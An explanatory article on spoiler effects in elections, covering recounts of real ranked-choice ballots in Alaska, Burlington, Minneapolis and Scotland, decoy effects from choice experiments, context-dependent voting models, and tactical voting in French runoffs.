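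The 2021 election for Minneapolis city council in Ward 2 produced a cycle among the last three candidates, Gordon, Arab and Worlobah. In the ballots from Graham-Squire and McCune, Arab beats Gordon by 4,324 to 4,099, Gordon beats Worlobah by 3,708 to 3,635, and Worlobah beats Arab by 4,056 to 4,037. Instant runoff eliminated Gordon and elected Worlobah over Arab by 19 votes. If Arab is removed from the ballots, Gordon wins. But whichever of the three had won, removing one of the losers would have changed the winner, so we can't blame instant runoff in particular, as we could in Alaska.

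### How often the rules fail

Published failure rates range from about 1% to 100%, mostly because researchers count different things as failures.

The highest violation rates come from simulations of Arrow's condition in its two-profile form. Pandit and Cutrone (2023), in *Evaluating Fairness of Voting Systems*, generated 10,000 random electorates for each setting and tested 13 voting rules. For every pair of candidates, they recorded the group's order, then generated 500 more profiles with the same number of voters preferring each candidate to the other. They counted a violation if the group's order of the pair changed in any of the 500.

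The study used two models of random voters. Under impartial culture, each voter is equally likely to hold any possible ranking. Under impartial anonymous culture, each possible tally of how many voters hold each ranking is equally likely. With three candidates and 10,000 voters, plurality and instant runoff violated the condition every time under both models. The Borda count violated it every time under the first model and 84% of the time under the second. With four candidates, every rule tested except pairwise majority violated it at least 98% of the time under the second model. Pairwise majority never violates the condition, but it produced cycles in 9% of three-candidate electorates under the first model and 6% under the second.

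The simulation tests whether different opinions about C could have changed the order of A and B, whereas the recount tests whether removing C from the actual ballots changes it. These figures therefore don't mean that 84% of Borda elections have a spoiler. Instant runoff passes the recount on the original Trump, Kasich and Rubio ballots, since Kasich wins with or without Rubio. In Pandit and Cutrone's test, those ballots would count as a violation if the random profiles included the one in which the Rubio and Kasich groups swap sizes. Trump wins in that profile, even though 60 of every 100 voters still prefer Kasich to him.

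Random voters are also a poor model of real ones. Under impartial culture, a large electorate splits almost evenly among the possible rankings, so nearly every contest is close and small changes can reverse the result.

Real ballots produce far lower rates. Graham-Squire and McCune collected 182 American instant-runoff elections from 2004 to 2022 in which nobody had a majority of first choices. They found a spoiler in three (1.6%), those in Burlington, Minneapolis and Alaska. They estimate that at least 100 more elections had a first-choice majority winner. Removing losers can't change the result of those elections, because it never takes a first choice away from the winner, so including them would lower the rate to about 1%. The search may have missed some spoilers, because the definition covers removing several losers at once. The 2013 election for mayor of Minneapolis had 35 candidates,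 which makes billions of combinations. In large fields they checked single candidates and pairs, and in the largest they also checked the last ten candidates left in the count.

A team of mathematicians studied about 2,000 ranked elections from the United States, Australia and Scotland, along with 60 million simulated ones. They wrote in the Milwaukee Independent that plurality produced a spoiler up to 15 times as often as instant runoff. That is the largest gap they found, so a typical gap would be smaller. Working out a plurality result from ranked ballots also means assuming that people would have voted for their first choice, and some of them wouldn't have.

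*Empirical Analysis of Ranked Choice Voting Methods*, from the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy, covers about 4,000 real elections and ranks instant runoff among the best performers, along with rules that elect any candidate who beats all others head to head. The ranking is based on several criteria, and spoilers are only one of them.

Scotland has the largest set of comparable ballots. Its local councils fill three or four seats per ward by single transferable vote, a version of instant runoff for several winners. A candidate who reaches a set quota of votes wins a seat, and any votes above the quota pass to the next names on the ballots. Brubach and colleagues took 999 of these elections, removed each losing candidate in turn, and checked whether the set of winners changed. It changed in 49 elections under the Scottish rule and in 24 under Meek's version, which lowers the quota as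 ballots run out of names. It would have changed in 105 if each voter had a single vote, the closest equivalent to plurality when there are several seats.

One of the 49 was Edinburgh's Ward 5 in 2022, where all six losing candidates were spoilers, including one with 17 first choices. Nicolson, who won a seat, was 0.6 of a vote short of the quota after the sixth round. In the seventh round a large transfer took Nicolson far past it, and most of the surplus went to Bandel, who narrowly won the last seat. If any one of the losers is removed, either Nicolson reaches the quota sooner and has a smaller surplus to pass on, or the other transfers change, and in both cases Bandel loses. With a single seat, the losers can't all be spoilers, because the candidate with the fewest first choices is eliminated first anyway and removing that candidate changes nothing.

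For the Borda count, the result depends on how candidates left off a ballot are scored. If they get zero points, 44 of the 999 elections have a spoiler. If they all get the points for the next free place, 165 do. For example, if a ballot in an eight-candidate race lists only A and then S, the second method gives A 8 points, S 7 and everyone else 6. Without S, A gets 7 and everyone else still gets 6, so S's presence doubles A's lead over them. This fits the finding that in 94% of the spoiler cases under this method, the people who put the spoiler first preferred the candidate who won because of the spoiler to the one who lost out. This is the opposite of the usual picture, in which a spoiler takes votes from a similar candidate.

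Sana and colleagues also measure the size of the failure. They remove each candidate in turn, recount the ballots, and count how many pairs of the remaining candidates change order. They divide the total by the largest possible number of swaps, which is m(m − 1)(m − 2)/2 for m candidates, and subtract the result from 1. A score of 1 means that no recount changes the order of the remaining candidates, and 0 means that every recount reverses it.

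With three candidates, three pairs can swap order when the other candidate is removed. In Alaska, instant runoff ranks Peltola first, Palin second and Begich third. Removing Palin puts Begich above Peltola, removing Peltola puts Begich above Palin, and removing Begich changes nothing. Two of the three pairs swap, so the score is 1 − 2/3, or 1/3. Plurality in Burlington scores 0, the lowest possible, because it ranks Wright first, Kiss second and Montroll third, and all three head-to-head results reverse that order.

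Sana and colleagues applied the score to 1,070 Scottish elections, and the Borda count most often scored best. In Renfrewshire's Ward 2 in 2022, with five candidates and 30 possible swaps, Borda scored 0.93 (2 swaps), plurality 0.80 (6 swaps) and single transferable vote 0.73 (8 swaps). Brubach and colleagues counted 165 spoilers under Borda, but only 44 with the method Sana and colleagues use, which gives zero points to candidates left off a ballot. Sana and colleagues also score the order of all the candidates, whereas Brubach and colleagues look only at who wins a seat. Single transferable vote does worse on the wider measure because the order in which losers are eliminated is easy to change.

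| Evidence | What counts as a failure | Plurality | Instant runoff | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandit and Cutrone: random electorates, three candidates, 10,000 voters, all profiles equally likely | Different opinions about C could change the order of A and B | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| Graham-Squire and McCune: 182 American elections without a first-choice majority | Striking one or more losers changes the winner | Not tested | 1.6% | Not tested |
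| Brubach and colleagues: 999 Scottish elections, using versions of the rules for several seats | Striking one loser changes who wins seats | 10.5% | 4.9% | 4.4% or 16.5%, depending on how blanks score |

### Incomplete and insincere ballots

A recount can only use the preferences voters marked, and in the Alaska election about 30% of ballots named only one candidate. Recounting without Palin means discarding the 21,272 ballots that listed only her. Those voters may not have cared whether Begich or Peltola won, or they may have had a preference they didn't mark.

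Begich won the recount by 8,408 votes, so Peltola would have needed about 70% of the voters who listed only Palin to overturn it. Of Palin's supporters who named a second choice, 90% named Begich, so the result looks safe. In Burlington, Kiss would have needed about 73% of the voters who listed only Wright. Three quarters of Wright's supporters with a recorded preference between Kiss and Montroll chose Montroll, so that result looks fairly safe too. The Minneapolis result is much less certain. Gordon won the recount by 73 votes, and 1,572 ballots listed Arab but neither Gordon nor Worlobah. If just over 52% of those voters preferred Worlobah, there was no spoiler and no cycle.

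Some of the blanks in Minneapolis may not have been the voters' choice, because the city lets people rank only three candidates however many are running. In 72 of the 182 American elections, the ballot had too few spaces to rank every candidate. Dickerson, Martin and McCune, in *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation*, point out that changing this limit can change the winner even if voters' preferences stay fixed. This may be rare in practice. *Simpler Than You Think* (2026) tested what would happen if voters had filled in the rest of their ballots in 106 elections in New York City and Alaska. Fewer than 8 had more than a trivial chance of a different winner, and in 3 a different winner was likely. That study looked at the official result, though, and a recount without a leading candidate may depend more on the missing rankings.

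Insincere rankings are harder to deal with because nothing on a ballot shows that it is insincere, and they can hide a failure of independence. Suppose 2,582 of the Alaskans who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola third had decided that Palin couldn't win and put Begich first. Palin would have been eliminated by one vote, and Begich would have beaten Peltola. A recount without Palin would still have elected Begich, although nobody's preferences were different.

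Insincere rankings can also make the rule seem more responsible for a violation than it is. In the earlier Borda count example, 40 Trump voters put Rubio second to push Kasich down. Trump wins the full count, but Kasich wins both the recount and a fresh vote without Rubio by 60 to 40, since those voters can then put only Trump above him. The winner changes only between the full count and the recount, so the rule alone seems responsible, although honest ballots would have produced the same winner in both.

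There is some reason to think the ballots behind the observed instant-runoff rates were sincere. In August 2022, Palin's supporters could probably have foreseen that she would lose to Peltola and that their best hope of a Republican win was to rank Begich first, but few seem to have done so. Graham-Squire and McCune found that they hardly changed how they voted in November, even with the August result to learn from. The comparisons between rules are less reliable because they apply rules that the voters were not using. Brubach and colleagues warn that their ballots come from single transferable vote elections and that other rules, especially those without proportional representation, would give voters different incentives when ranking candidates. The Borda figures for Scotland therefore assume that Scottish voters would not have responded to a Borda count by ranking strong rivals lower.

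Ballots that record only one choice, as in Florida in 2000, aren't enough for this kind of recount. A vote for Ralph Nader doesn't show which of the other candidates the voter preferred, so finding out what his voters would have done without him requires other evidence.

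## Whether a new candidate changes what voters prefer

A recount does not show whether some voters rank A and B differently when C is running. We can rarely check this in elections, because nobody holds the same election twice with different candidates. Most of the evidence comes from marketing researchers and psychologists, who for more than forty years have added options to lists and recorded what people choose.

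### Three ways an added option can move people

Suppose a newspaper grades two candidates out of ten on economic and foreign policy. A gets 8 and 4, and B gets 4 and 8, so a voter who cares equally about both subjects has no reason to favour either. Three kinds of newcomer could tip this voter toward A:

| Effect | Newcomer's grades (economy, foreign policy) | How the newcomer compares | Usual result |
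|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction | 7 and 3 | Worse than A on both, better than B on the economy | A gains |
| Compromise | 10 and 1 | Like A, but more extreme | A becomes the middle option and gains |
| Withdrawn option | 9 and 5, then drops out | Better than A on both, worse than B on foreign policy | The newcomer's supporters move to A |

Researchers call the newcomer a decoy and A, the option it helps, the target. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported this attraction effect in 1982. One common explanation is that the decoy can settle a hard choice by giving people a reason to pick A, because A beats the decoy outright and B does not. In 1989, Simonson reported the compromise effect in *Choice Based on Reasons*, finding that brands tend to gain share when they become the middle option. Both effects tended to be stronger among people who expected to have to justify their choice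 to others.

Under plurality, a spoiler takes votes from the candidate most like them, but in the attraction effect a decoy increases that candidate's support. Both can happen in the same election, and the vote totals then show only the net effect.

The attraction effect also violates regularity, a weaker condition than Luce's. Luce's condition fixes the ratio between the chances of choosing A and B, while regularity requires only that adding an option never raise the probability of choosing an existing one. Suppose A and B each get 50% on their own. If C enters and the shares become 45% for A, 35% for B and 20% for C, the ratio has changed but regularity holds, because neither A nor B has gained. If they become 58%, 40% and 2%, regularity fails because A has gained. Castillo (2019), in *The attraction effect and its explanations*, points out that even a model in which people's tastes fluctuate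 at random satisfies regularity, provided they always pick what they like best at that moment. Violations are therefore hard to attribute to random changes in taste.

### Experiments with candidates, policies and job applicants

*Could Ralph Nader's Entrance and Exit Have Helped Al Gore?* (Hedgcock, Rao and Chen, 2009) describes an early political study by Pan, O'Curry and Pitts (1995), which reported that Ross Perot's entry into the 1992 presidential race helped whichever of George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton people saw as more like him. If voters disagree about which candidate was more like Perot, the effect pushes them in opposite directions and may largely cancel out in the national totals.

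Kaisa Herne's *Decoy alternatives in policy choices* (1997) applied the idea to policies rather than candidates and covered both attraction and compromise decoys. Castillo lists it among the studies that observed the attraction effect.

Hedgcock and colleagues studied what happens when a candidate enters a race and then leaves. In their pilot study, 113 students imagined answering a newspaper poll about three unnamed presidential candidates. Each candidate came with ratings on economic and international policy, supposedly from students with similar beliefs. One candidate, the decoy, was better than another, the target, on one or both subjects. The control group read about all three but learned at once that the newspaper wanted a choice between only two. The other group chose among all three, then imagined that a week had passed and chose again without the decoy.

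| Share choosing | Control group | Other group, first choice | Other group, second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 19% | 0% | 39% |
| Rival | 81% | 28% | 61% |
| Decoy | Not available | 72% | Not available |

The target did twice as well when people had first been able to choose the decoy. All of its support came from people who had picked the decoy, 54% of whom switched to the target. Nobody who had first picked the rival switched.

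A later experiment with 118 people produced a similar gap, 39% against 58%. It also tested whether the gap depended on people committing themselves to the decoy. The target got 60% among those who had made a first choice and 54% among those who had only thought about one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

To find out why, Hedgcock and colleagues asked 109 students to choose between beers. The target cost $6.50 and had a quality score of 74, while the rival cost $4.40 and scored 63. The decoy matched the target's quality for $6.00. Among students who had first been able to choose the decoy, 64% chose the target, compared with 45% of the control group. They also rated quality as more important than price, while the control group gave the two about equal weight. Considering the decoy seems to have drawn students' attention to quality, even after it was no longer available. *Asymmetric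 dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* also found signs that the weights people form when a clearly inferior option is on the list carry over to a later choice. By analogy, a candidate who campaigns on the environment and then drops out may leave voters caring more about that issue.

The title's comparison to Nader goes further than this evidence supports. Everyone in the control group had also read about the third candidate, but as someone who was never available. The experiments therefore don't compare a candidate who enters and leaves with a race in which voters had never heard of the candidate. Participants only imagined the week's delay and the reason for leaving, which the researchers chose to be neutral, whereas real candidates often withdraw after a scandal or a run of defeats.

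However, the result complicates the comparison between a recount and a fresh vote, because C may still influence people who vote again after C has withdrawn. That vote could have a different winner from one in a race that C never entered.

Hiring resembles an election more than choosing a beer does, since people choose between people. *Social Decoys* reports seven experiments with 6,312 participants. In the first, 773 people imagined hiring a consultant. One male candidate scored high on warmth and low on competence, and the other scored the reverse. Some participants saw only these two, and others also saw one of four decoys. An attraction decoy was a little worse than one candidate on both scores, and a compromise decoy was a more extreme version of one candidate. Participants then rated how likely they were to hire each person and named an hourly wage.

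The two original candidates' relative hiring ratings depended on which decoy, if any, was present. Across the experiments, compromise decoys helped the candidate they resembled when that candidate went against a stereotype, as a warm but less competent man did. Attraction decoys often helped such candidates too. Changing how much participants saw of each candidate's warmth and competence could produce a similar shift without a third candidate, which fits the explanation that decoys redirect attention.

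The procedure probably made the decoys more influential than they would be in an election. Participants who saw a decoy had to rate it before the other two so that it would serve as an anchor, whereas voters can ignore a minor candidate.

Whether voters take the new candidate seriously may also matter. Earlier studies of third-party candidates disagreed about whether moderate voters move toward the similar major candidate or away. Adelphi University describes a December 2025 study by Gavriel Knafo and Joel Weinberger that could reconcile them. Participants who saw the third candidate as a serious contender leaned toward the major candidate who was more like them, while those who saw the third candidate as unserious leaned toward the other one. The university's account gives no sample size or effect sizes, so this is more a hypothesis to test than an established pattern.

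There is also some evidence from real votes. Callander and Wilson (2006), in *Context-dependent Voting*, analysed data from the 1996 US congressional election and found that the other candidates in a race significantly affected how people voted. But candidates are not randomly assigned to districts, so a district that attracts an unusual candidate may also have unusual voters.

### Where the effect disappears

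In nearly all of the experiments with candidates, people saw politicians or applicants as pairs of scores. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, suspected that the scores were producing the attraction effect. They ran 19 studies in which people could taste, see or recognise at least one feature of the options, which included drinks, fruit, films and hotel rooms. None showed the effect, and the decoy often seemed to hurt the option it resembled. Offering diluted grape Kool-Aid alongside the normal cherry and grape versions cut grape's share from 53% to 39%, although the drop fell just short of statistical significance.

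They then kept the options the same and changed only their presentation. People chose between a safe gamble and a risky one, with or without a decoy slightly worse than the risky gamble. Some saw the chances of winning as percentages, and others as the shaded part of a wheel.

| Experiment | Chances shown as | Risky gamble's share without decoy | With decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 507 people | Percentages | 14% | 28% |
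| 507 people | Shaded wheel | 24% | 26% |
| 791 people | Percentages | 21% | 37% |
| 791 people | Shaded wheel | 34% | 35% |

The decoy worked only when people could compare numbers. Frederick and colleagues also tried and failed to replicate all five earlier studies they knew of that had reported the effect with less stylised options. This is a serious problem for applying the effect to elections, because voters learn about candidates from speeches, party labels, friends and news reports, from which they can rarely tell that C is exactly one point worse than A on the economy. Hedgcock and colleagues used ratings in their political experiments, and *Social Decoys* turned its scores into rows of hearts and stars because of the finding that decoys need numbers.

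Huber and colleagues replied in 2014 that many of the failures came from studies that did not meet conditions the effect needs. According to the summary in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava, 2025), the effect weakens if people already strongly prefer one of the original options, can't easily see that the decoy is worse, differ in how they weigh the attributes, or strongly like or dislike the decoy. Trendl and colleagues (2021) met all these conditions in a test with films and found an effect of almost exactly zero.

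Elections usually don't meet several of these conditions. Party supporters start with strong preferences, voters disagree about which issues matter, and people tend to either strongly support or dislike minor candidates. If the effect does occur in elections, it is most likely among undecided voters who have no strong feelings about the new candidate.

Rath and colleagues think researchers have also overlooked a condition. When people compare whole options, a decoy must be clearly worse than the target but not clearly worse than the competitor. People offered only the target and the decoy should nearly always pick the target, while people offered only the competitor and the decoy should split about evenly.

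The newspaper's grades show how easily a decoy can fail this. A voter who compares the candidates one subject at a time sees that the attraction decoy, with 7 and 3, loses to A on both subjects but beats B on the economy. A voter who adds up the grades gives A 12, B 12 and the decoy 10, so the decoy is two points behind both and gives this voter no reason to favour A.

Rath and colleagues tested the idea by asking people to judge the size of shapes. When students compared the shapes in pairs, stars met the condition well, while the rectangles used in earlier studies met it only weakly. With three shapes arranged in a triangle, a layout in which other studies had found the effect reversed, the stars produced an attraction effect and the rectangles did not. Judging shapes is very different from choosing candidates, but the same condition can be applied to voters. If the attraction effect explains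 why 12 voters left Kasich for Trump when Rubio entered, those voters should have found Rubio clearly worse than Trump and about as good as Kasich.

However, *Empirical Validation of the Attraction Effect Using Randomized Field Experiments* (Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino, 2024) reports real-world evidence of the effect from a randomised experiment on purchases, so it is not confined to laboratories. Shops do show prices and specifications, though, which makes them more like a laboratory than a polling station is.

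### From vote shares to individual voters

Most of these experiments show different lists to different groups and compare the shares. As with the plurality totals for Kasich and Trump, the ratio between A and B can change without anyone changing their mind, because C may take more of B's supporters than of A's.

The inference is stronger if A's own share goes up, say from 50% to 58%. People with fixed rankings may leave A for C, but C's arrival gives them no reason to switch to A. If people were randomly assigned to groups, and the groups are large enough to be alike, about 8 in every 100 must be choosing A only because C is there. Frederick and colleagues used this strict test for attraction, counting a gain as the decoy's effect only if the target's own share rose.

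Even then, we can't say which people changed. The 8 may be the only ones who moved, or 20 may have moved to A and 12 away from A. The pilot study by Hedgcock and colleagues has the same limitation. It implies that some students would have chosen differently if the decoy had never been available, but no student picked the rival and then the target. Opinion polls are weaker evidence than either, because the people who answer a poll before C enters may differ from those who answer afterwards, and other news will have come out in between.

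To show that a person has reversed a preference, a researcher has to ask that person twice. Castillo did this with 207 people who chose between gambles and played one of their choices for real money. Each pair had a safer gamble and a riskier one. The pair appeared in one booklet with a decoy that resembled the safer gamble, and in the other with a decoy that resembled the riskier one.

People sometimes switch by mistake, so Castillo counted switches in the direction the decoys should push people and subtracted switches in the opposite direction. Random mistakes should be equally common both ways and cancel out. The net figure was about 7% of choices, compared with about 24% in a similar experiment by Herne (1999), who also paid people according to their choices. Almost half of Castillo's subjects, 100 of the 207, chose the same way almost every time.

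Castillo also compared separate groups with and without a decoy. Adding an ordinary attraction decoy raised the safer gamble's share by 5.3 percentage points and the riskier gamble's by 1 point, which was not statistically significant.

Suppose that 5 in every 100 voters switch from preferring Kasich to preferring Trump when Rubio enters. If Kasich led Trump 60 to 40 head to head, he would still lead 55 to 45, but a lead of 52 to 48 would become a deficit of 47 to 53. Changes of this size could reverse close contests, but they could not explain the loss of a 20-point lead. To reverse a result, the switches would also have to go mostly in one direction, which is less likely if voters disagree about whom Rubio resembles.

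A political version of Castillo's design would ask the same voters to rank the candidates twice, some time apart, once with C on the list and once without. Half of them would see the list with C first, and the rest would see it second. Another group would rank the same list twice, to measure how much people's answers change anyway. However, participants who see A and B, and then A and B with an obvious decoy, may guess what the researcher wants. Castillo avoided comparing the same person's answers with and without a decoy for this reason.

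### When changing one's mind is reasonable

Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* gives an example of a changed preference that isn't an error. A guest at a dinner party would like an apple, but only one is left in the basket. She leaves it because taking the last one would be rude. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. Adding the second apple changes her choice between the first apple and nothing, which breaks contraction consistency. Yet her aim is the same in both cases, to enjoy an apple if she can do so politely.

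A voter's principles can make her choice depend on who else is running. Suppose she leans right but refuses to support whoever is furthest to the right. If A is on the right and B is in the centre, she votes for B. If C enters to the right of A, she can vote for A. An experimenter would record this as a compromise effect, but she could explain and defend her choice.

One reply is that the options themselves differ between the two menus. Taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different acts, and a person can rank both consistently. Likewise, supporting A as the most extreme candidate differs from supporting A as a moderate. This reply preserves the voter's consistency, but if "A with C running" and "A without C running" always count as different options, menu consistency no longer rules out any choice.

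It seems better to keep the candidates as they are and ask why the voter changed. A useful test is whether voters would stand by their choice after learning that C's presence had prompted it. The dinner guest would, but someone who picked a risky gamble because a slightly worse one was next to it might well be embarrassed.

In *Context-dependent voting and political ambiguity*, Callander and Wilson (2008) build a formal model of voters who judge each candidate against the others. They think such comparisons are especially likely to affect choices in politics because people vote rarely, a single vote has little influence, and the candidates and issues keep changing, so voters get few chances to learn what they prefer.

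Each candidate and each voter has a position on a line from left to right. The voter's rating of candidate L, when the only rival is R, is

α × d(L) + δ × c(L, R).

The direct part, d, falls as L's distance from the voter grows, and it can include a fixed bonus for qualities such as competence. The contextual part, c, compares L with R. It is positive if L is closer to the voter and negative if L is further away, and it is further from zero the more clearly one candidate beats the other. R's contextual part has the same size and the opposite sign. The weights on d and c are α and δ, and if δ is zero the voter ignores the context. One formula Callander and Wilson give for c is R's distance divided by the sum of the two distances, minus one half.

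If the candidates differ only in distance, context can't reverse a voter's order of two candidates with clear positions, because the closer one scores higher on both parts. A bonus makes a reversal possible. Suppose both weights are 1, the direct part is minus the squared distance plus any bonus, and a voter compares each candidate with every rival in turn and adds up the results. A is at distance 1, B is at distance 2 with a bonus of 3.4, and C is at distance 4 with no bonus.

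| | Direct part | Compared with each other | Total without C | Compared with C | Total with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.00 | +0.17 | −0.83 | +0.30 | −0.53 |
| B | −0.60 | −0.17 | −0.77 | +0.17 | −0.60 |

Without C, the voter prefers B. C's total of about −16.5 is too low for the voter to choose it, but adding C makes A's closeness count for more, so the voter comes to prefer A.

In the model, such changes are systematic but not necessarily reasonable. Callander and Wilson show that voters of this kind develop a taste for vague candidates, even if they dislike risk when judging a candidate alone. If context matters enough to them, candidates respond by being vague. Unlike the dinner guest, these voters can then lose by following their own preferences, because they end up worse off than if every candidate had to take a clear position.

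### If voters have no single ranking

Arrow's framework gives each voter a single ranking that applies to every list of options. The dinner guest has no such ranking, and neither does the voter who switches from B to A when C enters. We can still keep part of Arrow's independence condition by requiring the group's choice from each list to depend only on how voters rank the candidates when offered that list.

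If a new candidate changes what voters prefer, we can't expect the group's ranking to stay consistent when the list of candidates changes. Suppose every voter prefers Kasich to Trump when Rubio is out of the race, and Trump to Kasich when Rubio is in it. A rule that respects unanimous preferences must elect Kasich when only he and Trump run, and rank Trump above Kasich when all three run. The group's ranking reverses because every voter's does, and a rule could avoid this only by overruling all of them in one of the two races.

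Allowing for such voters might seem to offer a way round Arrow's theorem, since it no longer makes sense to demand perfect consistency from the group. Kretz and Puppe explore how far this goes. In their model, each voter reports which candidates they would choose from every possible list, and may choose several from one list. The rule turns these reports into the group's choices. They require that:

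- if all voters make exactly the same choices, the group makes them too;
- whether the group chooses x from a list depends only on which voters choose x from that list, and extra support for x never hurts x;
- the group's choices meet whatever standard of consistency the voters' choices meet.

The middle independence requirement is stronger than Arrow's because it ignores what voters think of the other candidates on the same list. The results depend on which standard of consistency is used.

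| Standard for voters and group | Rules that meet the requirements |
|---|---|
| Contraction consistency, and a candidate chosen from each of two lists is also chosen from the combined list | Only dictatorship |
| Contraction consistency, and if everyone chosen from a long list is also on a shorter one, all those chosen from the shorter list are chosen from the long one | Only oligarchy: the group chooses every candidate that any member of a fixed set of voters chooses |
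| Always choose at least one candidate | Quotas, if the rule also treats all voters alike and all candidates on a list alike |

The dictatorship result closely resembles Arrow's, although it doesn't require voters to have full rankings. The result comes largely from the requirement about combined lists. If there are at least four candidates, that requirement gives one voter complete control over every list except the full one, even without contraction consistency. On the full list, the same voter can get any candidate chosen but can't always keep others out.

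The oligarchy may include every voter. Nobody then has special power, but the group chooses every candidate who is some voter's favourite among those available. Suppose one voter ranks a, b, c and another ranks c, b, a. The group chooses both candidates from the pair a and b, and both from the pair b and c. From all three it chooses only a and c, because b is nobody's favourite. Because the group chooses b from both pairs but not from all three, this rule fails the standard that leads to dictatorship.

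If 100 voters each pick one of three candidates, at least one must get 34 or more votes, so 34 is the highest quota that guarantees a winner. In Maskin's original profile, Trump has 40 votes, Kasich 35 and Rubio 25. Trump and Kasich both meet the quota, so the group chooses both. If Rubio leaves, the highest quota that guarantees a winner rises to 50. Kasich gets Rubio's votes and wins alone with 60, so Rubio's departure turns Trump from a joint winner into a loser.

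Kretz and Puppe show that, rounding aside, restoring contraction consistency requires the quota for the short list to be no higher than the quota for the long list. If 34 votes are also enough in the two-way race, Trump's 40 keep him in and the result is a tie. The group's choices are then consistent, but it can't choose between a candidate with 60% support and one with 40%.

They also consider a looser form of independence, under which the group's choice from a list may depend on all the voters' choices from that list, but not on their choices from other lists. Approval voting, in which the candidate chosen by the most voters wins, meets this condition but still breaks contraction consistency, even if every voter is consistent. Suppose three voters rank x, y, z; y, x, z; and z, y, x, and each approves only their favourite. All three candidates tie. Without z, the last voter approves y, and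 x loses to y by two votes to one.

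## Whether a new candidate changes how people vote

Voters can keep the same preference between A and B when C enters and still vote differently. Some whose favourite is C vote for A or B instead, because C can't win and they want to influence the result. Political scientists call this tactical or strategic voting. Others vote for C whatever the likely result, which is called expressive voting, although under plurality this leaves them no say between A and B. Still others vote only because C is running.

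### The same preferences and different votes

The table below uses Maskin's original profile, in which 60 of every 100 people prefer Kasich to Trump. Nobody changes their mind in any row:

| What people do | Rule | Result with Rubio | Result without Rubio | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes for their favourite | Plurality | Trump 40, Kasich 35, Rubio 25 | Kasich 60, Trump 40 | Yes |
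| 10 Rubio supporters vote for Kasich | Plurality | Kasich 45, Trump 40, Rubio 15 | Kasich 60, Trump 40 | No |
| 11 Kasich supporters put Trump first when Rubio is running | Instant runoff | Trump 51, Rubio 25, Kasich 24 | Kasich 60, Trump 40 | Yes |
| Rubio's supporters stay home without him | Plurality | Trump 40, Kasich 35, Rubio 25 | Trump 40, Kasich 35 | No |
| Rubio's supporters stay home without him | Pairwise majority | Kasich 60, Trump 40 | Trump 40, Kasich 35 | Yes |

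Under plurality, expressive voting by Rubio's supporters produces the reversal and tactical voting hides it. Under instant runoff, tactical voting can also create a reversal. Suppose a misleading poll puts Kasich in last place, and 11 of his supporters rank Trump first to keep Rubio out. Trump then wins an immediate majority. If those 11 had voted honestly despite the poll, Kasich would have won and there would have been no reversal.

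If Rubio's supporters vote only when he runs, plurality elects Trump both times, and the reversal in the top row disappears. Under pairwise majority, the same behaviour creates a reversal, because his 25 supporters all rank Kasich above Trump. Pairwise majority meets Arrow's condition, and no voter changed their ranking of Kasich and Trump. The result changed because 100 people voted in one election and 75 in the other, and Arrow's condition applies only when the voters are the same.

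### How many people abandon a favourite

The French political scientist Maurice Duverger argued in 1954 that voters dislike wasting their votes, so under plurality they mostly end up choosing between two front-runners. Later theorists turned this into formal models in which the front-runner whom the majority prefers usually wins. If voters behaved like this, spoilers would be rare even under plurality, because voters would correct for the rule's weakness themselves.

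Surveys suggest that many voters stick with their favourite. *Expressive Voting and Its Cost* (Pons and Tricaud, 2017) reviews estimates that between 3% and 17% of voters choose someone else. These figures understate how readily people abandon their favourite, because most voters already favour a front-runner and have no reason to switch. A study of Germany, where people vote for a party list under proportional rules and a local candidate under plurality, estimated that about a third of voters are strategic.

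The estimate also depends on how researchers identify a favourite. *Did Ralph Nader Elect George W. Bush?* (Burden 2001) uses a national survey in which people rated how warmly they felt toward each 2000 presidential candidate. Of those who rated Ralph Nader highest, only 9% voted for him, while 52% chose Al Gore and 38% chose George W. Bush. Burden reads this as an extraordinary amount of strategic voting. But on the same ratings Nader would have beaten every rival head to head, including Gore by 527 to 500, though he won under 3% of the vote. Some respondents probably felt warmly toward an outsider they didn't want as president, so the ratings exaggerate how many people voted for someone other than their favourite.

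Some voters who abandon their favourite party choose a smaller one. *Reallocating Wasted Votes in Proportional Parliamentary Elections with Thresholds* (2025) compares the party that survey participants ranked first with the one they voted for or meant to vote for. For most participants these were the same. Among the rest, some chose a party with more votes than their favourite, and others chose one with fewer. In some cases the favourite was sure of seats and the smaller party was in danger of missing the threshold for entering parliament. These voters may have been trying to rescue a likely coalition partner, which they would have had no reason to do without a threshold.

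### French runoffs with two or three candidates

Ideally, we would measure a third candidate's effect by holding the same election with and without that candidate. French parliamentary and local elections come close to this. If nobody wins outright in the first round, the top two candidates advance to a runoff a week later, along with anyone else whose votes amount to at least 12.5% of registered citizens. The runoff uses plurality rule, so the candidate with the most votes wins.

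Places with a strong third candidate differ from other places in many ways, so comparing all three-way runoffs with all two-way runoffs would be misleading. Pons and Tricaud instead compared places where the third candidate finished just above the 12.5% threshold with places where the third candidate finished just below it. Whether a candidate gets 12.4% or 12.6% is largely luck. The result is also hard to manipulate, because the threshold is a share of registered citizens, so a campaign would have to predict turnout as well as its own support. Across 7,257 races between 1978 and 2015, Pons and Tricaud found no unusual cluster of candidates just above the threshold, and no jump there in first-round turnout, the number of candidates or the closeness of the race.

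About half of the third candidates who qualify drop out. Near the threshold, qualifying raises the chance of a third candidate in the runoff from zero to about 55%, so Pons and Tricaud divide the differences they see by 0.55. A 2.2-point jump in turnout at the threshold, for example, would imply that a third candidate who stays in raises turnout by 2.2 / 0.55 = 4 points. The results therefore describe races in which the third candidate chose to stay. Parties on the same side usually agree that the weaker candidate will withdraw, so these races tend to be among three political camps.

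In *Expressive voting and its costs*, Pons, Tricaud and McIntyre (2019) measure the effects of a third runoff candidate as shares of registered citizens. Turnout rises by 4.0 percentage points and blank or spoiled ballots fall by 3.7 points, so the share who vote for a candidate rises by 7.8 points (after rounding). The top two candidates together lose 6.9 points.

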